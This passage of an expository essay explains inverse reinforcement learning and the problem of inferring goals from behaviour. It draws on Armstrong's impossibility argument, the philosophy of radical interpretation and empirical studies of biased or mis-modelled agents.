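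One of Armstrong's readers objected to a related argument. Everyone might agree that a person wants one thing, the reader said, and then decide after more thought and with better information that she wants another. This seems right, since people do revise their shared opinions about each other. But the reader could define what the person "actually" wants only as what people would conclude after such reflection, so humans are still the judges.

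### Alice at the poker table

Some of the agents in the impossibility proof are hard to take seriously, such as one that always does what it hates. *Poker example* describes a more ordinary case, which Armstrong credits to Xavier O'Rourke. Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of poker. Alice has four tens, and only one possible pair of cards in Bob's hand would beat her. Bob has been playing very confidently and has just raised the bet. Alice can call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards, or fold and give up the hand.

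Alice may think Bob is very unlikely to have the one pair that beats her, or she may take his confidence as a sign that he has it. She may want to win money, but she may also want to take Bob home and think he will be more receptive if she lets him win.

| What Alice believes | If she wants money | If she wants to lose to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob has the worse hand | She calls | She folds |
| Bob has the winning hand | She folds | She calls |

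Suppose Alice calls. Either she wants the money and thinks she is ahead, or she wants Bob and thinks she is behind. If all four combinations of goal and belief were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she wants money is still 0.5. But an observer who was 90 per cent sure that she thought she was ahead would now be 90 per cent sure that she wants money, while one who was 90 per cent sure that she thought she was behind would be just as confident that she wants Bob.

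Watching Alice for the rest of the evening may not reveal her goal. If she played hard for money earlier, she may have wanted Bob to enjoy beating a worthy opponent. If she goes home with him, she may have wanted the money and settled for him after losing. The observer could ask her, but people have strong reasons to lie about both poker and sex. Giving Alice more options, such as raising the bet, would rule out some explanations, but a realistic observer would also have to consider more motives and more beliefs she might have about how Bob would react.

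Even so, most people would expect to find out eventually whether Alice wants money or Bob, and Armstrong agrees that they usually could. A human Alice who wanted money would sooner or later behave differently from one who wanted Bob. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong lists some of the evidence they might use: how Alice responds when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does if she sees his cards.

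But this evidence helps only an observer who knows how people work. The observer assumes that people are more honest with close friends than with opponents, and that a player who has seen that she is beaten and still pays to stay in probably wants to lose. Without such assumptions, the observer couldn't rule out a non-human Alice who wants Bob but behaves exactly like the human Alice who wants money. She ignores his flirting, tells her friends she is there for the cash, and folds when she sees that he has the better hand, because her planner never turns her desire for Bob into actions that would bring her closer to him. Nor could the observer rule out a non-human Alice who wants money but keeps losing it to Bob.

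Armstrong considers these agents plausible, though not human. That is hard to accept without an explanation of what makes the first Alice's desire a desire *for Bob*, if it never affects what she does or says in the way such a desire normally would.

### How alike are human observers?

Armstrong expects people's modules to be similar because evolution is "colossally lazy" and tends to reuse what it has. He accepts that they vary somewhat between people and cultures, and cites the psychologist Joan Miller's *Culture and the Development of Everyday Social Explanation* (1984). Miller asked Americans and Hindus in India to explain things that people they knew had done. American adults more often mentioned the person's character, and Indian adults more often mentioned the circumstances. Young children in the two countries differed much less, so people seem to learn at least part of this habit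 as they grow up.

Miller's results are consistent with Americans and Indians agreeing about goals. Two people can agree that a man was trying to avoid a meeting but disagree about whether he did so because he is a coward or because his boss was difficult. These explanations lead to different predictions, since an observer who blames his character will expect him to avoid meetings in his next job too, while one who blames the boss won't.

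Other evidence suggests that people use different methods for different people. Ames (2004), in *Inside the Mind Reader's Tool Kit*, compared projection (assuming that someone thinks and wants what you would) with stereotyping (relying on your beliefs about that person's group). People projected more and stereotyped less when they felt more similar to the person they were judging.

Mitchell, Macrae and Banaji (2006) found a related difference in the brain. They asked people to judge the opinions of two strangers, one who shared their political outlook and one who didn't. A lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, which is also active when people think about themselves, responded more to the similar stranger, and an upper part responded more to the dissimilar one. This suggests that E in Armstrong's formula stands for more than one process, though brain scans can't show which judgements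 were more accurate.

People could still agree about each other's goals if they projected from similar minds and had learned the same stereotypes. But if they all believe a wrong stereotype, they will agree on the wrong answer. There would be little reason to trust either method with an alien. An observer who found the alien charming might project her own wants onto it, and one who found it repulsive might rely on stereotypes from films about invasions.

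### Would more information help?

Armstrong predicts that humans and aliens would each interpret the other's motives in ways the other would consider wrong, "no matter how much information either of us had". His main evidence is anthropomorphism. People attribute motives to the wind, the stars and the stock market, using the same mental module that works fairly well on other people. A person with a weaker module would make fewer of these mistakes but would misread humans more often. Armstrong concludes that the module evolved to deal with humans and isn't pure logic that would work on any agent.

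This is good evidence that the human faculty is specialised, but it doesn't support the claim about information. One reader pointed out that people stop treating natural processes as agents once they understand the mechanism. Anyone who learns that ice moves the stones in Death Valley can see that the stones aren't trying to get anywhere. But that correction was easy because the stones have no goals, whereas the alien presumably does, and the human has to work out what they are.

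One reader argued that people might learn to read other kinds of mind, as long as those minds were fairly consistent and couldn't lie perfectly, because people have long traded with distant civilisations that thought very differently from them and can learn the small signs that give an animal away. The reply was that humans are extraordinarily alike compared with all the minds there could be, and recognise anger and fear in one another everywhere. Armstrong thinks that the people of seventh-century China would seem stranger to a modern observer than the aliens in *Star Trek*, who are mostly exaggerated modern humans. Even so, those people would be very ordinary compared with a truly alien mind.

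The same reader pointed out that a person can in principle simulate any computation, however slowly. That might let her predict everything the alien does, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, even complete predictions aren't enough to determine its goals.

### Teaching an alien the word "want"

In a reply to *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argued that people don't need a special module to understand motivation, just as they don't need one to understand doorknobs. A child hears "doorknob" in ten situations, notices what they have in common, and attaches the word to that. She knows what a doorknob is, even though she will be unsure whether a few odd objects count.

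Byrnes thinks an alien could learn about human motivation in the same way. One of its ten examples might be that if someone in a normal state of mind says "I want to do X", that person is probably motivated to do X. From examples like this, and plenty of videos and other unlabelled information about people, the alien could form a concept that matches the human one except in borderline cases. It would have to divide the world into categories roughly as humans do, which Byrnes finds plausible because humans and aliens live in the same universe, but it would not need human motives or biases.

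He also doubted that people lose the ability to recognise motives when they stop feeling for someone. A prison guard who no longer sees the prisoners as people can still tell when one is trying to escape. Armstrong replied that such coldness tends to come with errors, such as seeing the other side as more united than it is. Both can be right, since recognising an escape attempt takes much less insight than understanding a political movement.

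Armstrong's main objection was that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are observers' interpretations of agents, and that no physical fact can settle which interpretation is right.

Byrnes answered with a story about a new factory worker who follows an experienced colleague around. Several times a day she says that the Big Machine is "flooping" again, hits it, and says she thinks that fixed it. He gradually notices that when the machine is flooping, it usually makes a certain noise, a belt is usually loose, and a gear has usually slipped. In some cases neither of them could say whether it is flooping, but he has learned the word. In the same way, an alien could learn "wants to take a walk", "wants to braid their hair" and "wants to be accepted", and eventually learn what they have in common.

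Byrnes saw no conflict between this and the impossibility theorem. He took the theorem to be about fitting people's behaviour to a model of an agent pursuing a reward function, and he thought that model fitted people badly anyway. His alien would first learn to predict people without dividing them into a planner and a reward function. It would then use the labelled examples to pick out a loose category of behaviour. The more examples it had, the less its own way of generalising would matter, and with an astronomical number it could look up the answer.

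Byrnes had described the model as a "boundedly rational" agent, one that is mostly sensible and errs only when it fails to work something out. Armstrong pointed out that the theorem covers agents that pursue a reward function in any way at all. Byrnes accepted the correction but maintained that his point still stood.

This is a valid objection to the claim that no amount of information would help. But the labels add something that more observation could not. An alien that had only recorded what people say might treat "I want to take a walk" as a sound they make before walks. From a label, the alien would learn to accept the remark as correct. Human teachers would thus give the alien their normative assumptions without having to write them down.

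Much of the dispute is about which question the alien is trying to answer. If it wants to know what humans call wanting, it can learn that from human labels, much as it would learn what humans call a doorknob. If it wants to know what humans really want, by some standard of its own, it may have no reason to trust those labels. Armstrong can't easily insist on the second question, because he defines an error about a human's wants as a departure from how humans read one another. An alien that learned to judge wants as humans do would not be making errors in that sense. His prediction is therefore much more convincing for aliens that rely on their own instincts than for aliens willing to learn from human judgments.

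The alien would still have difficulty with borderline cases. If its ten examples all involve people who say they want something and then do it, it can't tell whether "wanting" means having a motive or just saying you have one. It also needs examples such as a smoker who says she wants to quit and then lights another cigarette. But some human teachers would say that she wants to quit and others that she really wants to smoke, and more examples help only if the teachers agree. People seldom need to settle whether something odd is a doorknob, but they often argue about cases like the smoker's because what they should do for her depends on the answer.

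### Charity, humanity and a man called Karl

Philosophers have long worked on a very similar problem, which they call radical interpretation. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, but nothing about his mind, and is trying to find out what he believes, wants and means by his words. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how anyone would work them out in practice. His answer relies on six principles drawn from common sense about people.

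Four of the principles mainly concern Karl's language. Of the other two, the Rationalization Principle requires the interpreter to find beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, those beliefs and desires should make raising it his best option. The Principle of Charity requires the interpreter to see Karl as believing and wanting what she thinks he ought to.

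Lewis takes the idea of charity from Donald Davidson, who looked for an interpretation that makes a speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Davidson needed charity because he was trying to work out both what a speaker believes and what his sentences mean. If a man points at a dog and says an unknown word, the word might mean "dog", or it might mean "cat" and he might be mistaken. Belief and meaning can offset each other, like belief and motive in Alice's poker game. A charitable interpreter favours "dog", because that reading makes the man right.

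An interpreter who applies charity too simply will misread the man on the doorstep. She can see his keys on the hall table, so she will assume he believes they are there, and she won't be able to explain why he is patting his pockets. In *Reference, Meaning and Belief* (1973), Richard Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, under which the interpreter assumes that the man's beliefs and desires relate to each other and to the world much as her own do. She can then conclude that he has forgotten where he put the keys, as she might have done.

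Lewis makes a similar allowance. Ideally, the interpreter and Karl would share a way of learning from evidence and a set of basic values, and would differ only because different things have happened to them. He accepts that this is too simple, since upbringing can also affect values, such as whether Karl has learned to like raw eel.

These principles exclude an agent that always does what it hates, because its desires would give it no good reason for its actions. Lewis would therefore not have found the impossibility theorem very disturbing. He wrote that if someone proved that the known principles allowed two perfect but different interpretations of Karl, this would show only that philosophers had not yet found all the principles. He called this a credo, and it is more a statement of faith than an argument. He did accept that some people fit no interpretation perfectly, and that there may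 be no exact answer to what a compulsive thief wants.

An alien that followed the Principle of Charity would interpret Karl according to its own view of what he ought to want. Lewis anticipated the complaint that charity relies on our own opinion, and asked whether it would be better to use an opinion we don't hold. This is a fair reply for one interpreter, but it gives two interpreters with different values no reason to agree. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson observe in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that the problem arises even among humans. If three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence interpret the same woman charitably, they will interpret her differently.

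Decision theory seemed to offer Lewis and Davidson a more objective method. If a person's preferences meet certain conditions, a theorem lets an interpreter calculate numbers that represent how strongly the person believes and desires things. But a preference for tea over coffee is already a mental state, so the interpreter has to work out the person's preferences before using the theorem. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing version of this method leaves more than one interpretation open, doesn't apply to ordinary people, or needs information that the interpreter can't have.

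Lewis's principles also suggest an answer to the puzzle about the non-human Alice. If everything she does makes sense as an attempt to win money, the Rationalization Principle implies that she wants money. But Lewis added an exception in his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), using the example of a pocket calculator. In calculators of a certain model, a particular electrical state means that a particular number is stored. A defective calculator of that model might be in the same state but unable to use it normally. Lewis would still say that it had stored the number, because that is what the state means in calculators of its kind.

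Similarly, Karl might be in a state that counts as a desire for fame because it leads most humans to seek fame, even though it has no such effect on him. Alice could therefore want Bob and act only for money, if the same state led other members of her species to approach the people they wanted. Lewis thinks these cases have to be exceptions, so on his view there couldn't be a whole species of such Alices. If he is right, someone who meets a single alien may need to work out which other creatures are of its kind, and study them, before deciding what it wants.

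### What Dennett's Martians would miss

Armstrong treats goals as interpretations, but Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that an alien who ignored them would still miss something. His example, first suggested by the philosopher Robert Nozick, is Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict everything humans do by tracking particles. They don't need to think of humans as having beliefs or desires. When they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, they can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords.

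But the broker could have used different fingers and different words, or a colleague could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been the same. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern, which can be described only in terms of what people believe and want.

Dennett then imagines a contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear a Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating the car's entire route, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. If the Martian knew nothing about beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic.

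Dennett points out a flaw in his own story. A Martian who competes against someone must see its opponent as believing things and wanting to win. He concludes that beings who observe, theorise and communicate must think of *themselves* as having beliefs and desires, so they could fail to apply these ideas to humans but couldn't lack them altogether. If so, Byrnes's aliens would understand wanting before anyone gave them an example, and would only have to learn to recognise it in humans.

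On Dennett's account, a thing has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does. He excludes things we can already predict without this. His lectern behaves as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there, but we already knew it wouldn't move. This is a useful check on anthropomorphism but not a strict one, because Dennett accepts that the method works a little even on lightning. An electrician told him that lightning looks for the best way to the ground, and that he could protect a water pump by giving the lightning a better path.

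An observer using the method first assumes that the agent is perfectly rational, and lowers her estimate of its rationality only when she has to. She also assumes that it wants what it ought to want, which for a human includes survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain. These rules exclude most of the strange agents in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Dennett applies them successfully to clams, but biologists already know what is good for a clam. An observer who knew nothing about an alien's biology would have much less idea what it ought to want.

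The pattern may also have more than one good description. In 1981, Dennett thought that two radically different but equally good interpretations of the same human were possible in theory but "practically negligible". He took the possibility more seriously in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who each have a way of interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she will do, and each dismisses his own occasional failures as noise. But Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones disagrees.

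If Ella does kill herself, Brown seems to have understood her better than Jones did. But Jones may have been right just as often when they disagreed about other things, such as whether she would order steak or lobster, and there may be no pattern in their successes that either could use to improve. Dennett argues that in that case, no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believed and wanted.

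Davidson thought such differences were harmless, like measuring the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Dennett thinks they matter more, because Brown and Jones make different predictions and disagree about which parts of Ella's behaviour are noise. Their disagreement is smaller than the one between Armstrong and Mindermann's rival explanations, which predict exactly the same behaviour, so no one could bet on one against the other. But Brown and Jones are both human. If Jones were an alien, he might predict Ella's behaviour as successfully as Brown does and still regard as noise some of the choices that Brown thinks matter most to her.

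## What goes wrong when an algorithm assumes the wrong kind of agent?

Brown and Jones disagree about which of Ella's choices are noise. An engineer writing an IRL algorithm has to settle that question before collecting any behaviour, because the algorithm needs a model of the planner. If that model is wrong, or "misspecified", further observations may only make the algorithm more confident in a wrong answer, as in the corridor.

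Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerned an observer who assumes nothing about the planner. Engineers always assume something, usually that people are roughly rational, and that assumption is usually close to right. They need to know how much damage the remaining error does.

### Four ways to misread a person

An observer may be wrong about an agent's options. If she doesn't know that the lift is broken, she may conclude that a man who climbs six flights of stairs every morning likes exercise. She may also count something as a choice when it isn't one. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it is debatable whether the movement shows what he values. A program that extracts actions from video either counts such reflexes as choices or leaves them out, and the IRL algorithm that uses its output makes the same assumption.

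An algorithm may be wrong about the agent's beliefs. Someone who never opens an old email account may have no interest in it or may have forgotten the password. An algorithm that assumes people remember everything can only attribute this to a lack of interest.

Biases cause a different kind of error. Suppose a woman has nine days to write a report, and finishing late is slightly worse than finishing early. If she were fully rational, she would write it on the first day or not at all, since waiting gains her nothing. An algorithm that assumes she is rational will therefore take each day of delay as evidence that she doesn't care about the report. When she writes it on the ninth day, the algorithm can only treat the whole sequence as noise. Most people would say she cared all along and procrastinated.

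Long-term plans are hard to infer even when the agent carries them out perfectly. Suppose a student revises every evening for 99 days and sits an exam on the hundredth. An algorithm that assumes she loves revising predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. An algorithm that assumes she is planning to pass the exam could get all 100 right, but if it has a detail of the plan wrong and makes two bad predictions, it will be less accurate than the first. An engineer who chooses between them by accuracy will then choose the wrong one. The mistake will show if the university cancels the exam, because the student will stop revising and the chosen algorithm will predict that she continues. Much of the available data wouldn't reveal the plan anyway, since websites typically record many people for a few minutes each and rarely follow one person for months.

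### The doughnut on the way to the café

A small calculation shows how a bias can reverse an inferred preference. A woman values a meal at a café at 8 and a doughnut at 5. She discounts a reward by dividing it by 1 plus the number of steps until she gets it:

present value = value / (1 + delay)

Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. Her road passes a doughnut shop, and the café is two steps farther on.

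| Steps to the doughnut shop | Present value of the doughnut | Present value of the café meal | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5/4 = 1.25 | 8/6 = 1.33 | Café |
| 2 | 5/3 = 1.67 | 8/5 = 1.60 | Doughnut |
| 1 | 5/2 = 2.50 | 8/4 = 2.00 | Doughnut |
| 0 (at the door) | 5/1 = 5.00 | 8/3 = 2.67 | Doughnut |

Three steps from the doughnut shop, she intends to eat at the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth nearly twice as much to her as the café meal, so she goes in. Someone with a constant discount factor γ would never change her mind like this, because each step forward would raise both present values in the same proportion.

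Now suppose an observer assumes that the woman takes whatever she values more. The observer gives equal priors to two possibilities, that the café is worth 8 to her and the doughnut 5, or the other way round. Using the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, the observer puts the probability that the woman prefers doughnuts at 0.95 after one visit to the shop and above 0.99 after two. A delivery service that relied on this estimate would bring her doughnuts for lunch, when she would have been better off with a route that avoided the shop.

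An observer who knows the discounting rule can use the lapse that misled the first observer to estimate roughly how much the woman values the café meal. Suppose this observer also knows that the doughnut is worth 5 and that the woman was heading for the café when she was three steps from the shop, perhaps because the woman told a friend so by phone. The café meal must then be worth more than 7.5, or the woman would already have preferred the doughnut, and less than 15, or she would have walked past the shop.

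### Writing the bias into the algorithm

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents an algorithm that makes this kind of inference without knowing the bias in advance. Its agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but near the end she passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. Another branch of the same doughnut chain was closer to where she started, so her path is poor whichever meal she prefers.

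Economists call an agent like Alice naive because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind at the shop. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She predicts her own weakness, so she takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnuts.

The algorithm applies Bayes' rule jointly over many possible agents, which differ in their preferences, beliefs, discount rate, level of noise and type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). From Alice's path it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the doughnut, but not strongly enough to have resisted the doughnut. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have taken her detour to eat there, not knowing it was closed. The algorithm assigns some probability to this explanation, as well as to temptation and noise.

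In another test, an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and a higher one when Evans and colleagues made very erratic agents less likely in the prior. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as noise. A probability of 0.59 indicates low confidence, which seems right given only three meals as evidence.

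Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of the two paths. The participants gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it, ahead of a wish for variety or a liking for long walks. They had already seen two episodes that suggested a preference for the café, which made temptation an easy explanation to think of. The comparison also takes human judgement as the standard. If Armstrong is right about the empathy module, this is a sensible test of whether the algorithm interprets people's behaviour as other people do, and there is no better standard available because the diners are imaginary.

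People sometimes choose badly because they misunderstand how their actions work. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that a person acts sensibly given her beliefs about the controls, even if those beliefs are wrong. The algorithm first infers these beliefs from her actions on tasks where the researchers know her goal. It then uses them to infer what she wants on new tasks.

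To infer what a player believes the controls do, an observer needs to see him attempt more than one known task. If she has only seen him try to reach one landing pad, she could explain any button he presses by supposing he believes that every button leads to that pad. With several pads, the same beliefs have to explain all his attempts. Reddy and colleagues also found it helpful to assume that people's beliefs about the controls are not too far from the truth.

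In simulations, a standard IRL algorithm failed to learn the rewards of users who misunderstood the controls, while the new method learned them accurately. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the one that learned the beliefs first. This is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because known goals provide information that behaviour alone doesn't.

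Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm explained their play best by assuming that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. A computer then worked out where each player expected a command to take the craft and substituted the command that would actually take it there. With this help, the players' success rate rose significantly. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that the game had carried out their *intended* actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

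The improvement suggests that the inferred beliefs were useful, but we can't compare them with what the players really believed. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might make landing easier even for someone who understood the game perfectly. The method also relied on a simple description of the players' beliefs, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks.

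### Learning the bias from data

Both these methods need a researcher to specify in advance what kind of mistake people make. If she picks the wrong kind, the results can be as bad as if she had picked none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. An algorithm that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and a helper acting on this inference might delete the paper so that he could enjoy writing it again.

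Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from behaviour. They trained a neural network to take a map and a reward function and produce a policy that reproduced the behaviour of simulated agents. These agents were naive or sophisticated discounters, overconfident or underconfident about whether their moves would succeed, or unable to look far ahead. The researchers then found the reward functions that made the trained network's output match the behaviour. They scored each reward function by calculating the best possible policy for it and measuring how much of the agent's true reward that policy would earn.

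When the network learned the planner and the rewards together with no further assumption, it scored about zero on average, the same as random reward functions would. Shah and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they gave the algorithm the true rewards for some of the tasks, so that it could learn the agent's biases there and use them to infer the rewards in the others. In the other, they assumed that the agent was close to rational, so they first trained the network to plan perfectly and then let it adjust to the observed behaviour. Starting from a rational planner makes the network unlikely to learn one that always minimises reward.

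Both remedies helped only a little. Shah told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he had expected the known rewards to be far more useful than the assumption of near-rationality, and was surprised that they were only slightly better on average. The network was also an inaccurate planner, which hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. An exact calculation based on a slightly wrong model of rationality would have worked better.

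That comparison depends on the neural networks of 2019, and a better network might reverse the result. A better network would not fix the failure that occurs without a further assumption, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to any network. By the time of the interview, Shah mostly agreed that a useful model mainly needs to give every action some probability and better actions a higher probability, which the Boltzmann rule does. He added that the rule goes wrong when people make the same mistake every time, because it has to treat the mistake as something they want.

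### Inferring goals from plans that fail

Some mistakes happen because planning takes effort. People think a few moves ahead, act, and think again when they get stuck. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) includes this behavior in the observer's model of the agent. The modeled agent searches for a plan up to a randomly chosen limit, carries out the most promising partial plan it found, and then plans again.

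In one of Tan and colleagues' mazes, an agent can collect one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. The agent wants the blue gem, which is behind two locked doors. It uses its first key on the nearer door without first picking up the other keys it needs, and can no longer reach the gem. An observer who assumes that agents achieve their goals can't explain this mistake. Their algorithm infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because an agent with a small planning budget could easily make it.

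The difference between noisy actions and limited planning also matters when an agent turns back. If the agent walks past a key and later returns for it, most people conclude that it has realised it needs the key. A Boltzmann model is slower to reach this conclusion, because it assigns some probability to agents undoing their steps at random. Tan and colleagues compared both models with the judgements of eight people on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. The correlation with people's average judgements was 0.89 for the limited-planning model and 0.51 for the Boltzmann model.

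The study was a small pilot with only eight people. An algorithm that resembles human observers also isn't necessarily more accurate. Late in the paths through the gem maze, the limited-planning model ranked the true goal first 74 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model had the unrealistic advantage of seeing the complete paths beforehand, but the limited-planning model had an advantage too, because some of the test paths came from the kind of agent it assumes.

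Some tests used agents that didn't match the algorithm's model. When five people moved through the maze, the algorithm ranked their true goal first 79 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. In a game of spelling words with blocks, it did so 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Accuracy sometimes rose when the mismatched agent planned better than the algorithm assumed, but in the block game it fell from 87 to 43 per cent when the agent relied on a crude rule of thumb and behaved almost randomly. It therefore seems safer to underestimate an agent's competence than to overestimate it. In all these tests, though, the algorithm had a list of at most 20 possible goals that included the true one.

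### How much error does how much damage?

These experiments each test a few particular mistakes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved more generally that a small error in the model of a person doesn't guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. For a suitably chosen bias, even a tiny change in behaviour can make the error in the reward arbitrarily large. But they also found conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Roughly, the evidence has to favour one reward function clearly enough that a slight change in behaviour can't change the inferred reward much.

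*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which mistaken assumptions about an agent are harmless. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent can safely be wrong about β, which affects only the scale of the inferred rewards. But under any of the standard models, the observer can't safely be wrong about the discount factor or where actions lead. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model of the agent can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

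The garden bench from the earlier example shows how a slightly wrong discount factor can have this effect. Suppose the figure gains 500 for getting onto the bench and loses 500 for leaving it, instead of 5. It doesn't discount, so it still takes the corridor. An observer who tests the right reward function but thinks γ is 0.9 will count the loss for slightly less than the gain, because it comes a step later. She will calculate that the garden is worth about 42 and the corridor −1.9, so when the figure takes the corridor, she will reject its actual reward function. Amounts larger than 500 would make her miscalculation larger still, even with the same error about γ.

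Few people like sitting down and dislike getting up by enormous, exactly equal amounts. The results are compatible because Skalse and Abate consider what could go wrong for any reward function, while Hong and colleagues' guarantee depends on conditions that exclude such cases. An engineer who knows a lot about people can reasonably hope that her case isn't one of them, but she has less reason to assume this with an unfamiliar agent.

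A model can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about how the agent decides. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that the standard exponential model can reproduce any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, most simply by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. If a woman on her way to lunch ends up with a doughnut nine times out of ten and at the café otherwise, a reward of −0.11 for the doughnut and −2.30 for the café fits her behaviour perfectly. The calculation gives these numbers even if she doesn't decide in the way the model assumes, in which case they may not be her actual rewards.

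### When a mistake is informative

From the woman's lapse at the doughnut shop, a well-informed observer could put two limits on how much she valued the café. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that many kinds of irrationality can help such an observer infer what an agent values. They altered the equation a rational agent uses to plan, which produced agents that were, for example, too optimistic or too short-sighted. They then measured how much an observer could learn from each.

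In one example, an agent stands near a hole with two rewards of different sizes nearby. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer can't tell from its move which one it prefers. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that the agent is an optimist can learn its preference from that move.

An agent's irrationality can help an observer infer its goals, but only if the observer models that irrationality correctly. When Chan and colleagues treated a systematically biased agent as a rational one that makes random errors, the inferences were sometimes so poor that the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep her prior.

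### Agents that are still learning

The experiments from 2015 to 2020 used small grids, simple games and a handful of participants. Later researchers modelled people who are unsure what their choices will lead to, or who differ in how they choose. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), this work still assumed that a person's way of acting stays the same over time. That is false for anyone trying something new. A person with a new film subscription may watch a western, two comedies and a documentary before finding out that she likes thrillers, and an observer who treats her early choices as settled preferences will be wrong about what she likes.

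Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what an observer can learn from two kinds of learner. The first is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can work out this learner's best option simply by guessing that it is whatever the learner chose last. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the whole reward function. Once the viewer watches nothing but thrillers, an observer can no longer tell from her choices whether she likes comedies nearly as much or can't stand them.

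The other learner gradually finds out the true rewards but always chooses by the Boltzmann rule, so it keeps making some inferior choices. The observer can estimate the whole reward function from how often the learner takes each option. If the viewer eventually chooses thrillers 70 per cent of the time, comedies 20 per cent and westerns 10 per cent, and β is 1, she values a thriller 1.25 more than a comedy (the natural logarithm of 70/20) and 1.95 more than a western (the natural logarithm of 70/10). Again, an imperfect agent reveals more than one that settles on the best choice, provided the observer knows the form of the imperfection. Here the observer has to know β and be sure that the viewer is getting closer to her true tastes.

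### Several demonstrators, none of them good

An engineer may also have recordings of many people who are all mediocre at a task in different ways. Methods based on the exponential rule tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible performance, without assuming any particular pattern of errors. Its method keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits.

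For example, suppose one person always takes door A, and the engineer knows that his choice is worth at most 1 less than the best one. Door B can then be worth at most 1 more than door A. If someone else always takes door B, and her choice is worth at most 0.2 less than the best one, door A can be worth at most 0.2 more than door B. Together, their choices limit the difference between the doors to a fairly narrow range, though neither person has to be choosing the best door. Kim and colleagues prove that adding another person never widens the range. With enough variety among the demonstrators, the set of possible reward functions can shrink almost to those under which the truly best policy is optimal, even if nobody comes close to following that policy.

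The guarantee holds only if the limits are correct. If the second person falls 2 short of the best outcome but the engineer has set his limit at 0.2, she will exclude the true reward function. She can't infer these limits from the behaviour, because calculating them requires knowing the rewards. They are another normative assumption, although an engineer may find it easier to judge how skilled someone is than to describe how he thinks. The method also fails to exclude some useless reward functions, such as one that values everything equally, so Kim and colleagues need further rules to choose among those that remain.

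### Rewards for somewhere new

An inferred reward function is most useful for predicting what an agent would do in new surroundings, but that is also where a wrong inference does the most harm. Assuming that the student loved revision caused no trouble until the exam disappeared. Watching a rational agent in two sufficiently different environments can remove much of the ambiguity about its reward, as the altered garden showed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) examines which environments an observer should choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. For instance, a robotics laboratory can easily change the weight of an object or the friction of a table, but it needs a skilled operator to demonstrate the task each time.

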